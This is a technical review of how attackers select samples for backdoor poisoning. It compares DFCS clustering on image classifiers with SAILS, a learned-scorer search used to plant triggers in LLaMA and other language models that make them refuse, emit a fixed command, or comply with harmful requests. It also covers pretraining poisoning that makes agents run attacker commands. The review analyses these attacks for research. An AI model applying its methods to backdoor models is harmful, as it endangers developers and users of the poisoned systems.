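An attacker who poisons the k highest-scoring candidates assumes that their individual contributions add up. This is the last of the four premises behind selection by score, and the poor results at the very top of the curvature and similarity rankings cast doubt on it.

### Redundant and complementary samples

Let V(S) be the value of a poison set S, such as the ASR of a model trained on it. Muhamed and colleagues write this value as a sum of effects:

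V(S) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ bᵢⱼ + …, where i and j run over the samples in S

Here c is the value without any poison, aᵢ is the effect of sample i alone, and bᵢⱼ is the joint effect of samples i and j minus the sum of their separate effects. The dots stand for the effects of larger groups. Two samples are redundant if bᵢⱼ is negative and complementary if it is positive. A pointwise score estimates aᵢ and omits the later terms.

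Suppose an attacker may poison two of four images. Images A and B are nearly identical trucks, C is a frog and D is a ship. On their own, they would raise the ASR from zero to 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%. With invented pairwise terms, the six possible sets are:

| Pair | Sum of single effects | Pairwise term | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 58 | −25 | 33% |
| A and C | 52 | 0 | 52% |
| A and D | 50 | 0 | 50% |
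| B and C | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| B and D | 48 | 0 | 48% |
| C and D | 42 | +15 | 57% |

The two images that do best individually make the worst pair. An attacker who notices that A and B are redundant can replace B with C and reach 52%, but the best pair, at 57%, consists of the two weakest images. A greedy search can't find that pair, because it starts with A, the best single image, and then looks for the best partner for it.

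Measuring all the pairwise terms is impractical. A pool of 900 candidates contains 404,550 pairs, and an attacker who has to train a model for each measurement can make a few thousand measurements at most.

Influence estimates usually ignore these terms as well. They treat the model's response as linear, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, extend the approximation by one term. Let uᵢ be the estimated shift in the model's parameters due to sample i, and let H describe the curvature of the loss that the person selecting the data wants to reduce. The interaction between two samples is then proportional to:

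κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H uⱼ

In the simplest case, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, κ is positive if the two samples shift the parameters in ways that affect the loss similarly. Adding both to the training data then reduces the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, so they are redundant.

For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar samples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. They did not study poisoning, but the rule plausibly applies to it. In a dirty-label attack with one target, all poisoned samples have the same label, so similar ones should be redundant. A poisoned image and its clean original have different labels, so they should be complementary. This fits Sun and colleagues' argument for choosing images that the trigger barely changes.

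Redundancy looks different when samples are removed instead of added. If either of two near-copies is enough to teach the model something, adding the first has a large effect and adding the second has almost none. Starting with both, removing one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the size of this effect for linear regression. If the data contain c copies of a sample, then:

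effect of removing all c copies ÷ effect of removing one = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

The leverage h measures how strongly a sample pulls the model's prediction for that sample towards its label. If two copies of a sample each have a leverage of 0.3, removing both has 3.5 times the effect of removing one.

This may explain why Xia and colleagues could remove many, but not all, of the poisoned samples that the model never forgot without lowering the ASR. Each sample may have been unnecessary only while similar ones remained.

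### Errors in the scores and errors in the sum

A ranking can select a poor set because the individual scores are wrong, which Muhamed and colleagues call precision loss. It can also do so when the scores are right but the samples' combined effect differs from the sum of their individual effects, which they call additivity loss. Better estimates of each sample's effect reduce only precision loss.

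Hu and colleagues separate errors in the scores from errors caused by ranking samples individually. They use linear regression, where they can calculate the exact effect of removing any sample. The usual influence estimate is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the sample's leverage, so it can miss even the single most influential sample. They prove that ranking samples by their exact effects can still select the wrong pair. Recalculating the scores after every choice partly solved this problem, and it also helped in their experiments with neural networks.

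These proofs show that adding up scores can fail, but not how often it does. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared summed influence estimates with the real effects of removing groups of samples from several datasets. The two correlated well, even where the estimates were far off in size. A ranking depends only on order, so such errors may do little harm. But the paper also showed that the correlation need not hold in general, and a good correlation across many groups does not guarantee that the few top-ranked groups, which an attacker would choose from, are ranked correctly.

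A set other than the best one may also work nearly as well. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives a way to find the exact optimum for a class of simple statistical problems. On benchmark datasets from several fields, greedy selection usually came close to the optimal value, although it often chose different samples.

In backdoor attacks on language models, Muhamed and colleagues found both kinds of error. Their main experiments use three tasks, in which the trigger should make LLaMA-3-8B refuse harmless requests, output a fixed command, or comply with harmful requests. One of their baselines is TRAK, an influence method that scores a candidate by comparing its gradient with the gradient that would strengthen the backdoor. They compared TRAK's ranking with the measured effect of adding each candidate alone. The rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for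 compliance. In the compliance task, only 3 of TRAK's top 100 candidates were among the 100 with the largest measured effects, when chance would give about 12. Poor results from influence methods therefore don't prove that adding up scores is the problem, since the scores themselves may be inaccurate.

Muhamed and colleagues also built sets greedily from real measurements. At each step, they tried every remaining candidate in a full training run and kept the one that helped most. In the refusal task, the ASR was 0% with two samples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

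They treat such jumps as evidence of interactions, but jumps could occur even if the samples' contributions simply added up. A model produces the target response only once that response becomes more likely than the alternatives, so the ASR can stay at zero while the backdoor grows stronger, and then jump. If this threshold were the whole explanation, the four best individual samples would still make the best set of four.

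The four samples with the best individual effects reached an ASR of only 49%, compared with 76% for the greedy set. Muhamed and colleagues ranked the samples by measured effects, so errors in estimating the scores can't explain this gap. Four copies of the single best sample, the most redundant set possible, gave an ASR of 0%. These results are the clearest evidence against the fourth premise, although they come from one task and one set size.

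### Covering the pool of candidates

Yang and colleagues avoid redundancy by making the poison set represent the whole pool. Their method, distributional feature coverage sample selection (DFCS), does not score candidates at all. For an attacker who may poison k images, it works as follows:

1. Take all training images outside the target class.
2. Pass them through a publicly available, pretrained image network and scale each image's features to the same length.
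3. Divide the images into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres so that the average squared distance from an image to its nearest centre is small.
4. From each cluster, select the image closest to the centre.

The number of clusters, k, equals the number of images to poison, so each cluster supplies one image. An attacker can reuse the selection with any trigger, but changing k changes the clusters, so poisoning one more image means selecting the whole set again.

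#### The rationale

Let hᵢ be the scaled features of candidate i, and let n be the number of candidates. Yang and colleagues measure how well a set S covers the pool by the coverage error:

Δ(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over s in S of ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖²

This is the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest selected image. Finding the set that minimises it exactly would require another search through an enormous number of combinations, so DFCS uses k-means to find a good approximation.

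Covering the pool has a cost when clusters differ in size. Every selected image counts equally in training, whether it stands for 500 candidates or 5,000. If wₛ is the share of candidates whose nearest selected image is s, the imbalance is:

Γ(S) = Σₛ |wₛ − 1/k|

Yang and colleagues combine the two quantities in a bound. Let A(i) be the influence estimate introduced earlier for poisoning candidate i. Apart from a constant factor, they prove that:

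|average of A over the pool − average of A over S| ≤ L × √Δ(S) + M × Γ(S)

L limits how much A can differ between images with similar features, and M is the largest size of A among the selected images. If both Δ and Γ are small, the poison set has nearly the same average effect as the pool.

But over many draws, random sets also have the same average effect as the pool, so the bound alone can't explain why DFCS would beat random selection. One possible explanation is that a small random set affects some kinds of test image strongly and others too weakly. The ASR counts only whether the model gives the target label, so an effect stronger than necessary on trucks doesn't make up for one that is too weak on frogs. A representative set would spread its effect more evenly.

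Yang and colleagues tested how the quantities in the bound relate across eleven ways of selecting images. Sets with a lower coverage error approximated the pool's average effect better, and coverage error had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the part of the approximation error it should influence. The correlation between the imbalance and its part of the error was weaker, at 0.45. These measurements used only the last layer of a network trained on clean data, so they support the analysis but do not show that coverage raises the ASR.

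#### Separating coverage from class balance

A set that covers the pool will usually include images from many classes, and that alone might explain its success. To find out, Yang and colleagues compared DFCS with sets that share some of its properties. They poisoned 20 images in CIFAR-10 with a patch and trained five models for each method:

| Comparison set | What it shares with DFCS | Advantage of DFCS in ASR | Runs in which DFCS did better |
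|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, same number from each class | Class counts | 11.0 points | 5 of 5 |
| One random image from each cluster | Clusters | 7.4 points | 5 of 5 |
| Central images of clusters formed within each class | Class counts and the choice of central images | 1.4 points | 4 of 5 |

Random images with the same class counts did much worse, so class balance is not the whole explanation. Clustering across the whole pool instead of within each class made little difference.

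The comparison with random images from each cluster is more surprising, because those sets also draw on every region of the pool but scored 7.4 points lower than the sets of central images. Central images reduce the coverage error, as the rationale requires, but they are also typical examples of their kind, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two properties. Typical images could be useful in themselves, like the easily recognisable ones that LPS selected on Tiny-ImageNet.

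#### Why variety alone fails

Yang and colleagues also replaced k-means with other ways of dividing the pool. Most worked about equally well, with an average ASR between 95% and 98%. The exception was k-center, which reached only about 51% and varied widely between runs. Random selection reached 81% in the same setting.

K-means reduces the average distance from a candidate to the selected images, while k-center reduces the largest distance, so k-center has to select an image near every outlier. Suppose the pool contains one badly overexposed photograph that resembles nothing else. Ignoring it hardly affects the average, but k-center may have to use one of its 20 images to cover it. The resulting set is very varied but represents most of the pool poorly.

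The selected images have to differ from one another and also resemble the images to which the attacker will later add the trigger, so diversity alone is not enough.

DFCS depended only slightly on the network that supplied the features. With five different pretrained networks, its average ASR was between 95.5% and 98.3%. The victim's training mattered more. The ASR was between 92.6% and 98.3% when the victim used SGD, but between 86.3% and 91.8% when it used Adam. The ASR also fell to 89.7% when the victim was a transformer. These tests and the controls all used the patch on CIFAR-10, so they don't show whether central images matter as much for other triggers or larger poison sets.

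### Learning to predict a set's strength

DFCS assumes that covering the pool makes a good poison set. Muhamed and colleagues make no such assumption and try to learn from examples which sets work. In outline, an attacker who uses their method, SAILS:

1. Fine-tunes the model on several hundred random poison sets and measures how strong each backdoor is.
2. Trains a small language model, the scorer, to predict this strength from the text of a set.
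3. Uses the scorer to rank a very large number of new sets.
4. Tests a few sets in real fine-tuning runs, mostly from the top of the ranking but with some random ones.
5. Adds the results to the scorer's training data and repeats the process, keeping the best set measured so far.

Scoring a set takes much less compute than training a model on it, so the attacker can consider far more sets than they could test by training. Muhamed and colleagues ranked 500,000 sets in each round and tested 10. The scorer learns to predict the loss on triggered inputs instead of the ASR because most random sets fail completely, so their ASRs would give it almost nothing to learn from. In the refusal task, 82% of random sets had an ASR of zero.

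#### Why the attacker tests the top sets

The highest-ranked set is often not the best one, because the top of any ranking tends to collect candidates whose scores are too high. Let V̂(S) be the predicted value of a set, S₁ the best of all the ranked sets, and S₂ the best of those tested. If the attacker tests only the top of the ranking, Muhamed and colleagues prove that:

V(S₁) − V(S₂) ≤ max(V(S₁) − V̂(S₁), 0) + min over tested sets S of max(V̂(S) − V(S), 0)

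The loss from testing only a few sets is at most the scorer's underestimate of the best set overall plus its smallest overestimate among the tested sets. The scorer can therefore greatly overestimate most of the tested sets without harm, as long as it is accurate for one of them and does not underestimate the best set overall.

Repeating the testing and retraining also matters. If the attacker tests the 10 highest-ranked of 500,000 sets, those are the top 0.002%. The chance that 500 random sets include even one from that range is about 1%, so the initial scorer has hardly any examples of the sets it will rank highest. Testing those sets and retraining the scorer on the results provides these examples. This raised the ASR by 3 to 8 points compared with using the same number of runs on random sets.

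#### Results on the small benchmarks

Muhamed and colleagues studied the spread in ASR from 3% to 80% mainly in "mini" versions of the three tasks, with 2 to 5 poisoned samples and 100 or 200 clean ones. The table gives the ASR on test prompts that played no part in selection:

| Method | Fine-tuning runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sets, mean | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
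| Random sets, best | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best influence method for each task | 10 | 42% | 58% | 41% | 47% |
| Influence method with an equal budget | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| Greedy construction | 1,600 to 4,500 | 76% | 97% | 61% | 78% |

With equal budgets, SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 21 points. Muhamed and colleagues emphasise a 30-point advantage, but in that comparison the influence methods could test only 10 sets while SAILS used 1,500 runs. With an equal budget, the influence method does no better on average than testing 1,500 random sets and keeping the best. Repeated testing alone therefore accounts for 32 of the 53 points between a typical random set and the SAILS result.

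The 77% figure also somewhat overstates SAILS's performance because it uses the best version for each task. In two tasks, the best version used the scorer to improve a set by replacing one sample at a time, but the same search reached only 54% in the compliance task. Ranking random sets, as outlined above, gave 67%, 88% and 62%, or 72% on average.

#### Larger runs and other systems

A scorer trained on small runs can also help choose sets for full-scale ones. Muhamed and colleagues trained their scorer on about 1,500 mini runs and then ranked sets for full-scale fine-tuning, with 5 or 9 poisoned samples, about 1,000 clean ones and twice as many epochs. After testing about 10 sets at full scale, they reached 80% for refusal, 69% for the command and 58% for compliance. The average was 69%, compared with 28% for a typical random set. The same computing time would have allowed 120 full-scale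 tests of random sets, the best of which averaged 52%. In the compliance task, SAILS was only 2 points ahead of the strongest influence method.

They also tried SAILS on other models and kinds of task:

| Model | Kind of task | Runs used by SAILS | Best random set | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | Refusing requests | About 370 | About 44% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | Writing code | 1,200 | 47% | 67% |
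| Qwen3-4B | Shopping on a simulated website | 750 | 84% | 91% |
| Kimi-K2.5, 1 trillion parameters | Refusing requests | 200 | 46% | 72% |

They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5 through a commercial service, without access to its parameters or gradients. Influence methods can't work without that access, but SAILS needs only the samples' text and the measured results.

The advantage was smallest in the shopping task, where the attacker chose 2 poisoned samples from 200. Only 19,900 such sets exist, so 750 random tests covered almost 4% of them. The median ASR of the tested sets was 0% and the mean was 8.5%, but the best set reached 84%. A scorer adds little to trial and error when the attacker can test a sizable share of the possible sets.

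Reinforcement learning did better on SmolLM. Muhamed and colleagues trained a language model to write poison sets and rewarded it based on real fine-tuning results. The method reached 74% but needed about 6,500 runs.

### How much of the gain comes from interactions

Muhamed and colleagues present SAILS as a way to capture interactions that influence scores miss. Their comparison of scorers suggests that better estimates of individual samples account for much of the gain. They trained several kinds of scorer on about 500 random sets and used each to rank 300 others. The table shows the average loss on triggered inputs for the ten highest-ranked sets, where a lower value means a stronger backdoor:

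| Scorer | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.861 | 0.364 | 0.602 |
| Linear model of average features | 0.322 | 0.224 | 0.426 |
| Language model, the default | 0.329 | 0.258 | 0.402 |
| Network that models pairs | 0.314 | 0.234 | 0.402 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.296 | 0.199 | 0.370 |

A linear model of the samples' average features is additive, because it scores a set by averaging one score per sample. It still did about as well as the scorers that can represent interactions, and it beat the default in two of the three tasks. Its main advantage over TRAK is that it learned from the results of complete training runs, whereas TRAK relies on gradients at a single point.

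However, the test may understate interactions. Four requests drawn at random from a pool of 900 rarely include near-copies, so they are unlikely to be redundant. Redundancy is more likely when an attacker picks the highest-scoring samples, because those tend to resemble one another.

#### Penalising similarity

The strongest evidence for redundancy comes from adding a penalty for similar samples to TRAK. The attacker builds the set one sample at a time, each time choosing the candidate i with the highest value of:

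(1 − λ) × TRAK score of i − λ × highest similarity between i and any sample already in S

With λ = 0, this is an ordinary ranking by score. In the full-scale refusal task, that ranking gave an ASR between 3% and 6%, however many candidates were available. With the best combination of penalty and pool size, the ASR rose to 76%, close to the 80% of SAILS. The individual scores were the same, so avoiding similar samples must account for the improvement. In the command task, the best result with a penalty was 49%, well below the 69% of SAILS. The 76% and 49% figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of many combinations.

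With λ = 1, the attacker ignores the scores and considers only variety. In the refusal task, this did even worse than ignoring variety, much as k-center did worse than random selection on images. Muhamed and colleagues' best sets covered a range of subjects, but the samples that worked well for refusal were entirely different from those that worked well for the command. Variety therefore helps only among samples that suit the target behaviour.

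#### When more candidates make the attack weaker

Enlarging the pool of candidates can weaken an attack, even though the larger pool still contains all the old candidates. On SmolLM, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 to 50,000. The sets selected with TRAK had higher TRAK scores, but their ASR fell from 36% to 16%. With SAILS, the ASR rose from 60% to 68%. The best random sets reached about 44% with either pool.

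A larger pool contains more good samples, but also more samples whose scores overstate how good they are. Picking only the top-ranked samples favours these overrated ones, and a larger pool contains more extreme cases. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. This effect may explain why samples from the top of the similarity and curvature rankings did worse than samples drawn at random from a wider group.

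Learned scorers have the same weakness. When Muhamed and colleagues searched too aggressively for sets that their scorer rated highly, the predicted strength improved while the real ASR sometimes fell below 10%. SAILS limits this problem by using real training runs to choose the final set.

### Unfamiliar models and more clean data

An attacker often can't fine-tune the exact model the victim will use. The earlier comparison of SAILS sets with random ones on nine other language models is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. It measures loss on triggered inputs, not ASR. In the refusal task, five of the six wins were by 0.03 or less. The best selected set also had a loss above 1 on five of the nine models. On LLaMA-3-8B, random sets with an average loss of 0.86 had an average ASR of only 4%, so the backdoor may hardly have worked on those five models with either kind of set.

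Transfer also varied by task. For the command, the selected sets had an average advantage on other LLaMA models but not on models from other families. For refusal and compliance, the model family made little difference. An attacker who knows only roughly what the victim will train can therefore expect a much smaller benefit than the main results suggest.

Muhamed and colleagues also doubled the number of clean samples while keeping the selected sets of poisoned samples the same. The ASR fell to 0% in all three tasks, for both SAILS and the influence methods.

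This result depends on full-batch training, in which the model processes the entire dataset before each update. Most developers use mini-batches and update the model after every few samples. With mini-batches and twice the clean data, the attack sometimes survived, with an ASR of up to 71% in individual runs. SAILS still did better than the influence methods on average.

Muhamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the randomness of mini-batches. The number of updates could also explain it. In full-batch training, doubling the clean data halves the weight of each poisoned sample in every update, while the number of updates stays the same. With mini-batches, a larger dataset also means more updates per epoch, so the poisoned samples keep about the same total weight. This would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data.

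The attack probably looks more fragile than it would with larger poison sets, because the sets were deliberately kept so small that any weakening can make the backdoor fail. Muhamed and colleagues did not test whether a few more samples would have restored it. They also did not test SAILS on poisoned pretraining data or against active defences.

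## How large the advantage over random poisoning is

Papers on selection report its advantage in two ways. The gain is the increase in ASR when the attacker poisons the same number of samples but chooses them better. The saving is the share of poisoned samples the attacker can leave out and still match the ASR of random selection. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same experiment.

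### Gains in ASR and savings in samples

Let R(n) be the ASR with n random samples and S(n) the ASR with n selected ones. Then:

gain(n) = S(n) − R(n)

saving(n) = 1 − m/n, where m is the number of selected samples for which S(m) = R(n)

Let b be the average rise in S for each sample added between m and n. The two measures are then related by:

saving(n) = gain(n) / (b × n)

Where the curve is nearly flat, b is close to zero, so even a small gain corresponds to a large saving.

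Xia and colleagues varied the replaced share α, which gives a full curve. The table compares default FUS with the version that returns a fully random set. The last two columns are interpolated linearly between the measured points.

| Poisoned images | ASR, random | ASR, FUS | Gain | Images FUS needs to match random | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.6% | 92.1% | 4.5 points | Below the measured range | Unknown |
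| 750 | 93.2% | 96.6% | 3.4 points | 560 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 94.1% | 97.7% | 3.6 points | 610 | 39% |
| 1,250 | 95.6% | 98.5% | 2.9 points | 690 | 44% |
| 1,500 | 96.3% | 99.0% | 2.7 points | 730 | 51% |
| 1,750 | 97.0% | 99.1% | 2.1 points | 840 | 52% |

Between 750 and 1,750 images, the gain falls by more than a third while the saving doubles, because the curve flattens.

Where ASR rises steeply with the number of poisoned images, a large gain in ASR can correspond to a small saving in images. In Zhu and colleagues' patch attack with 108 poisoned images, LPS raised the ASR by 14 points over random selection. By interpolation, LPS would have needed about 98 images to match random selection's ASR, a saving of about 10%. With 432 images, the gain was 2.4 points, but the saving was about 21%.

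Savings on the flat part of a curve are also less certain. If the random result for 1,750 images had been one point lower, the saving would have been 59% instead of 52%, and if it had been one point higher, the saving would have been 38%. One point is about the difference between an average random set and the best of ten in another of Xia and colleagues' tests.

Percentages also don't show how many samples the attacker saves. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 35 images selected by RD score gave an ASR of 94.0%, while 55 random images gave 92.7%. (These counts follow the poisoning rates in the paper's figures. The rates in its table are ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The saving is at least 36%, but that is only 20 images, compared with about 900 for the 52% saving in the table above.

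### Seven methods under the same conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the triggers, models and poisoning rates differ. Yang and colleagues tested seven ways of selecting images, using the same candidates, trigger, number of poisoned images and victim training for each. They also developed one of the seven methods, DFCS, and their paper is a preprint.

The table gives the average ASR (%) and standard deviation over five runs, with the number of poisoned images in brackets. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart.

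| Method | CIFAR-10, patch (20) | CIFAR-10, blended (20) | Tiny-ImageNet, patch (150) | Tiny-ImageNet, blended (100) | Imagenette, patch (23) | Imagenette, blended (94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.2 ± 2.3 | 87.3 ± 4.4 | 83.8 ± 2.3 | 93.3 ± 0.4 | 68.3 ± 14.7 | 86.3 ± 3.9 |
| FUS | 86.1 ± 3.9 | 88.4 ± 3.4 | 86.0 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 1.8 | 78.7 ± 5.7 | 92.6 ± 3.2 |
| RD score | 91.1 ± 4.1 | 92.8 ± 1.4 | 89.5 ± 0.3 | 94.4 ± 0.6 | 87.4 ± 3.2 | 91.7 ± 3.4 |
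| PFS | 85.7 ± 4.4 | 93.7 ± 0.6 | 83.4 ± 1.7 | 93.9 ± 2.0 | 83.4 ± 5.0 | 89.5 ± 2.8 |
| HFE | 84.3 ± 3.9 | 88.5 ± 2.4 | 86.8 ± 2.5 | 93.9 ± 2.7 | 84.5 ± 3.8 | 89.1 ± 2.7 |
| IFS | 86.2 ± 5.5 | 89.4 ± 1.4 | 91.1 ± 1.5 | 94.2 ± 1.7 | 85.4 ± 4.4 | 88.7 ± 4.0 |
| DFCS | 98.3 ± 0.7 | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 93.8 ± 0.6 | 98.2 ± 1.1 | 96.1 ± 1.7 | 95.0 ± 2.0 |

DFCS had the highest average in every setting. With the patch on CIFAR-10, it beat random selection by 17 points and the next best method by 7.

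Many of the other differences are too small for five runs to establish. With the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, FUS beat random selection by 1.1 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points. PFS did slightly worse than random selection with the patch on Tiny-ImageNet, which could also be due to chance. Only DFCS and the RD score beat random selection by more than twice the standard error in all six settings, while FUS did so in two.

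The comparison roughly reproduced PFS's earlier gains on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the developers of PFS reported average gains of 4.4 points with a patch and 7.4 with a blended picture, and Yang and colleagues found gains of 4.5 and 6.4. On Tiny-ImageNet, the developers reported gains of 4.4 and 8.4 points, while Yang and colleagues found a loss of 0.4 and a gain of 0.7. Yang and colleagues poisoned 100 or 150 images, compared with about 1,000 in the developers' tests, and used a general-purpose image network to extract features. Either change could explain the difference.

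DFCS itself has had no such check, because these are its developers' own results. Yang and colleagues chose a different number of poisoned images for each setting, and the gains could differ at other numbers. Their main test of this covers only 17 to 20 images on CIFAR-10. DFCS beat random selection and the RD score throughout that range, but the range is too narrow to show how many fewer poisoned images it needs.

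The gain also depends on the target class. The main experiments use a single target class, which is "airplane" on CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues tried all ten classes as targets with the patch, DFCS reached between 95% and 99% for nine of them. For "frog", DFCS reached about 89%, the RD score about 70% and random selection about 45%. The gain of DFCS over random selection was about 44 points for "frog", compared with 17 for "airplane".

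### What selection costs

Yang and colleagues also measured how long each method takes to select the images, not counting the victim's training time. The gains in this table are averages over the six settings above.

| Method | Average gain over random | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette | Trains a surrogate on the victim's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUS | 4.2 points | 3,542 s | 18,901 s | 2,800 s | Yes |
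| IFS | 5.8 points | 2,828 s | 21,329 s | 671 s | Yes |
| RD score | 7.8 points | 354 s | 795 s | 302 s | Yes |
| PFS | 4.9 points | 43 s | 101 s | 12 s | No |
| DFCS | 12.9 points | 21 s | 47 s | 5 s | No |
| HFE | 4.5 points | 2 s | 8 s | 6 s | No |

The patch attack on Imagenette inflates these averages, because random selection did unusually badly there. Without that attack, the average gain is 10.0 points for DFCS, 5.5 for the RD score, and between 2 and 3.5 for the others.

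Slower methods did not select better images. FUS took ten times as long as the RD score on CIFAR-10 and gained less. HFE only measures the amount of fine detail in each image, yet it did about as well as FUS on average.

Computing time is a minor obstacle for image classifiers of this size, since even the slowest selection took less than six hours. It matters more for language models, where Muhamed and colleagues used up to 1,500 fine-tuning runs to choose one poison set.

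Access to the data is harder to obtain. The methods in the comparison could choose from every image outside the target class, whereas someone who contributes 500 photographs to a collection of 50,000 normally sees only that 1%. This attacker could run DFCS on the 500 photographs, but the selected images would represent only the contribution, not the victim's full training set.

### What counts as a fair baseline

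An average random set is the right comparison for an attacker deciding whether to use selection, but it is less suitable for judging a selection rule. FUS trains ten surrogates by default, and an attacker could use the same computing time to test ten random sets and keep the best. If FUS can't beat that set, its benefit comes from repeated testing rather than from using forgetting events to choose samples.

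Xia and colleagues compare the best of 3 FUS runs with the best of 30 random draws. Muhamed and colleagues report both the average random set and the best of as many random sets as SAILS could test. Yang and colleagues report only the random average.

Their standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the missing baseline. If the ASR of random sets follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of B sets is:

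best of B = μ + e_B × σ

The factor e_B is about 0.85 for 3 sets, 1.54 for 10 and 2.04 for 30. For ten sets, the estimates are:

| Setting | Average random set | Estimated best of 10 | FUS | DFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 81.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 87.3% | 94.1% | 88.4% | 96.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 83.8% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 93.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blended | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 98.2% |
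| Imagenette, patch | 68.3% | 91.0% | 78.7% | 96.1% |
| Imagenette, blended | 86.3% | 92.3% | 92.6% | 95.0% |

By this estimate, FUS is no better than repeated testing in most settings and much worse in two. DFCS beats the best of ten training runs in every setting while using far less computing.

However, this estimate overstates how well random selection would do. Each run used a new random set and a newly trained victim, so some of the variation in ASR comes from training. An attacker who keeps the set with the highest measured ASR is partly selecting for luck in training, which does not carry over to the victim's model. If half of the variance comes from training, only half of the expected improvement carries over. FUS would then be ahead in four of the six settings, by about 3 points in two of them and by less than half a point in the other two. The standard deviations are also uncertain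 because there were only five runs per setting.

Testing several random poison sets and keeping the best helps less when the sets are large, because large sets differ less from one another. In Xia and colleagues' test at a mixing ratio of 3%, the best of ten random sets was about one point above the average. By the same formula, the best of 30 would be about 1.2 points above the average. This may be why FUS clearly beat the best of 30 in their experiments, which used hundreds of poisoned images or more, but has no clear advantage over the estimated best of ten when there are 20 poisoned images.

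The pool that the random samples are drawn from also matters. Both Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues exclude images of the target class, while Xia and colleagues include them. Excluding these less useful images doesn't require a selection method, so a baseline that includes them could make selection look better than it is. This probably had little effect on Xia and colleagues' results, since random sets with the same class proportions as the sets FUS selected did no better than ordinary random sets.

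Selection can also make an attack more reliable. Someone who poisons a public dataset usually gets one attempt, so a method that rarely fails may be worth more than its average gain suggests. Wu and colleagues found that results varied less with the RD score and forgetting counts than with random selection. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, results with DFCS varied less than with random selection in five of the six settings, but results with FUS varied more than with random selection in three.

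### When random selection is enough

The higher the ASR with random selection, the less another method can add. With the blended trigger on Tiny-ImageNet, random selection already reached 93.3%, and the five older methods added between 0.5 and 1.2 points. Whether random selection is good enough for dirty-label attacks, as Kirci and Gursoy argue, depends on the number of poisoned samples. With 20 patched images on CIFAR-10, random selection left room for a gain of 19 points.

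An attacker can also make up for poor samples by adding more of them. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, 750 images selected by FUS were about as effective as 1,600 random ones. Selection isn't worth the trouble if the attacker can easily add another 850 images, but it may be if the attacker can supply only a fixed amount of data or has to bribe an annotator for each label.

#### A near-constant number of documents

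Poisoned samples are probably easiest to add to the pretraining data of language models, because developers collect much of it from the public web. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger. If adversarial filtering halved that number, an attacker who can publish text freely would need only 125 fewer documents.

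Souly and colleagues began each poisoned document with a randomly chosen piece of ordinary text and placed the documents at random positions in the training data, so their figure of 250 documents applies to random poisoning. A well-chosen set might need fewer documents, but they did not test selection.

Souly and colleagues tested how the arrangement of the poison affects a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. When the poisoned samples were concentrated in fewer mini-batches, the model needed more of them to learn the behaviour. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of updates on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. An attacker who only supplies data usually can't control how the samples are distributed across mini-batches.

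#### Low poisoning rates in pretraining

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, gives an extreme example of a flat curve. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text), then fine-tuned them on clean data to turn them into chatbots. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%.

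An attacker who had planned to poison 0.1% could therefore have left out 90% of the poisoned documents at random and got the same result. A selection method tested only at these rates could appear to save 90% of the poison even if it selected no better than chance. Savings are meaningful only if the researchers also test random selection with the smaller number of documents.

More complex behaviours need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion parameters, then trained it on clean data to act as an agent. They gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. At lower poisoning rates, the results for a rare text trigger were:

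| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents, approximately | ASR after all training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The backdoor was still present at the lowest poisoning rate, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But it almost never worked, even with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues describe the near-constant number of documents as a result for simpler payloads. The comparison is not exact, because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining and did not check whether it would survive the later stages.

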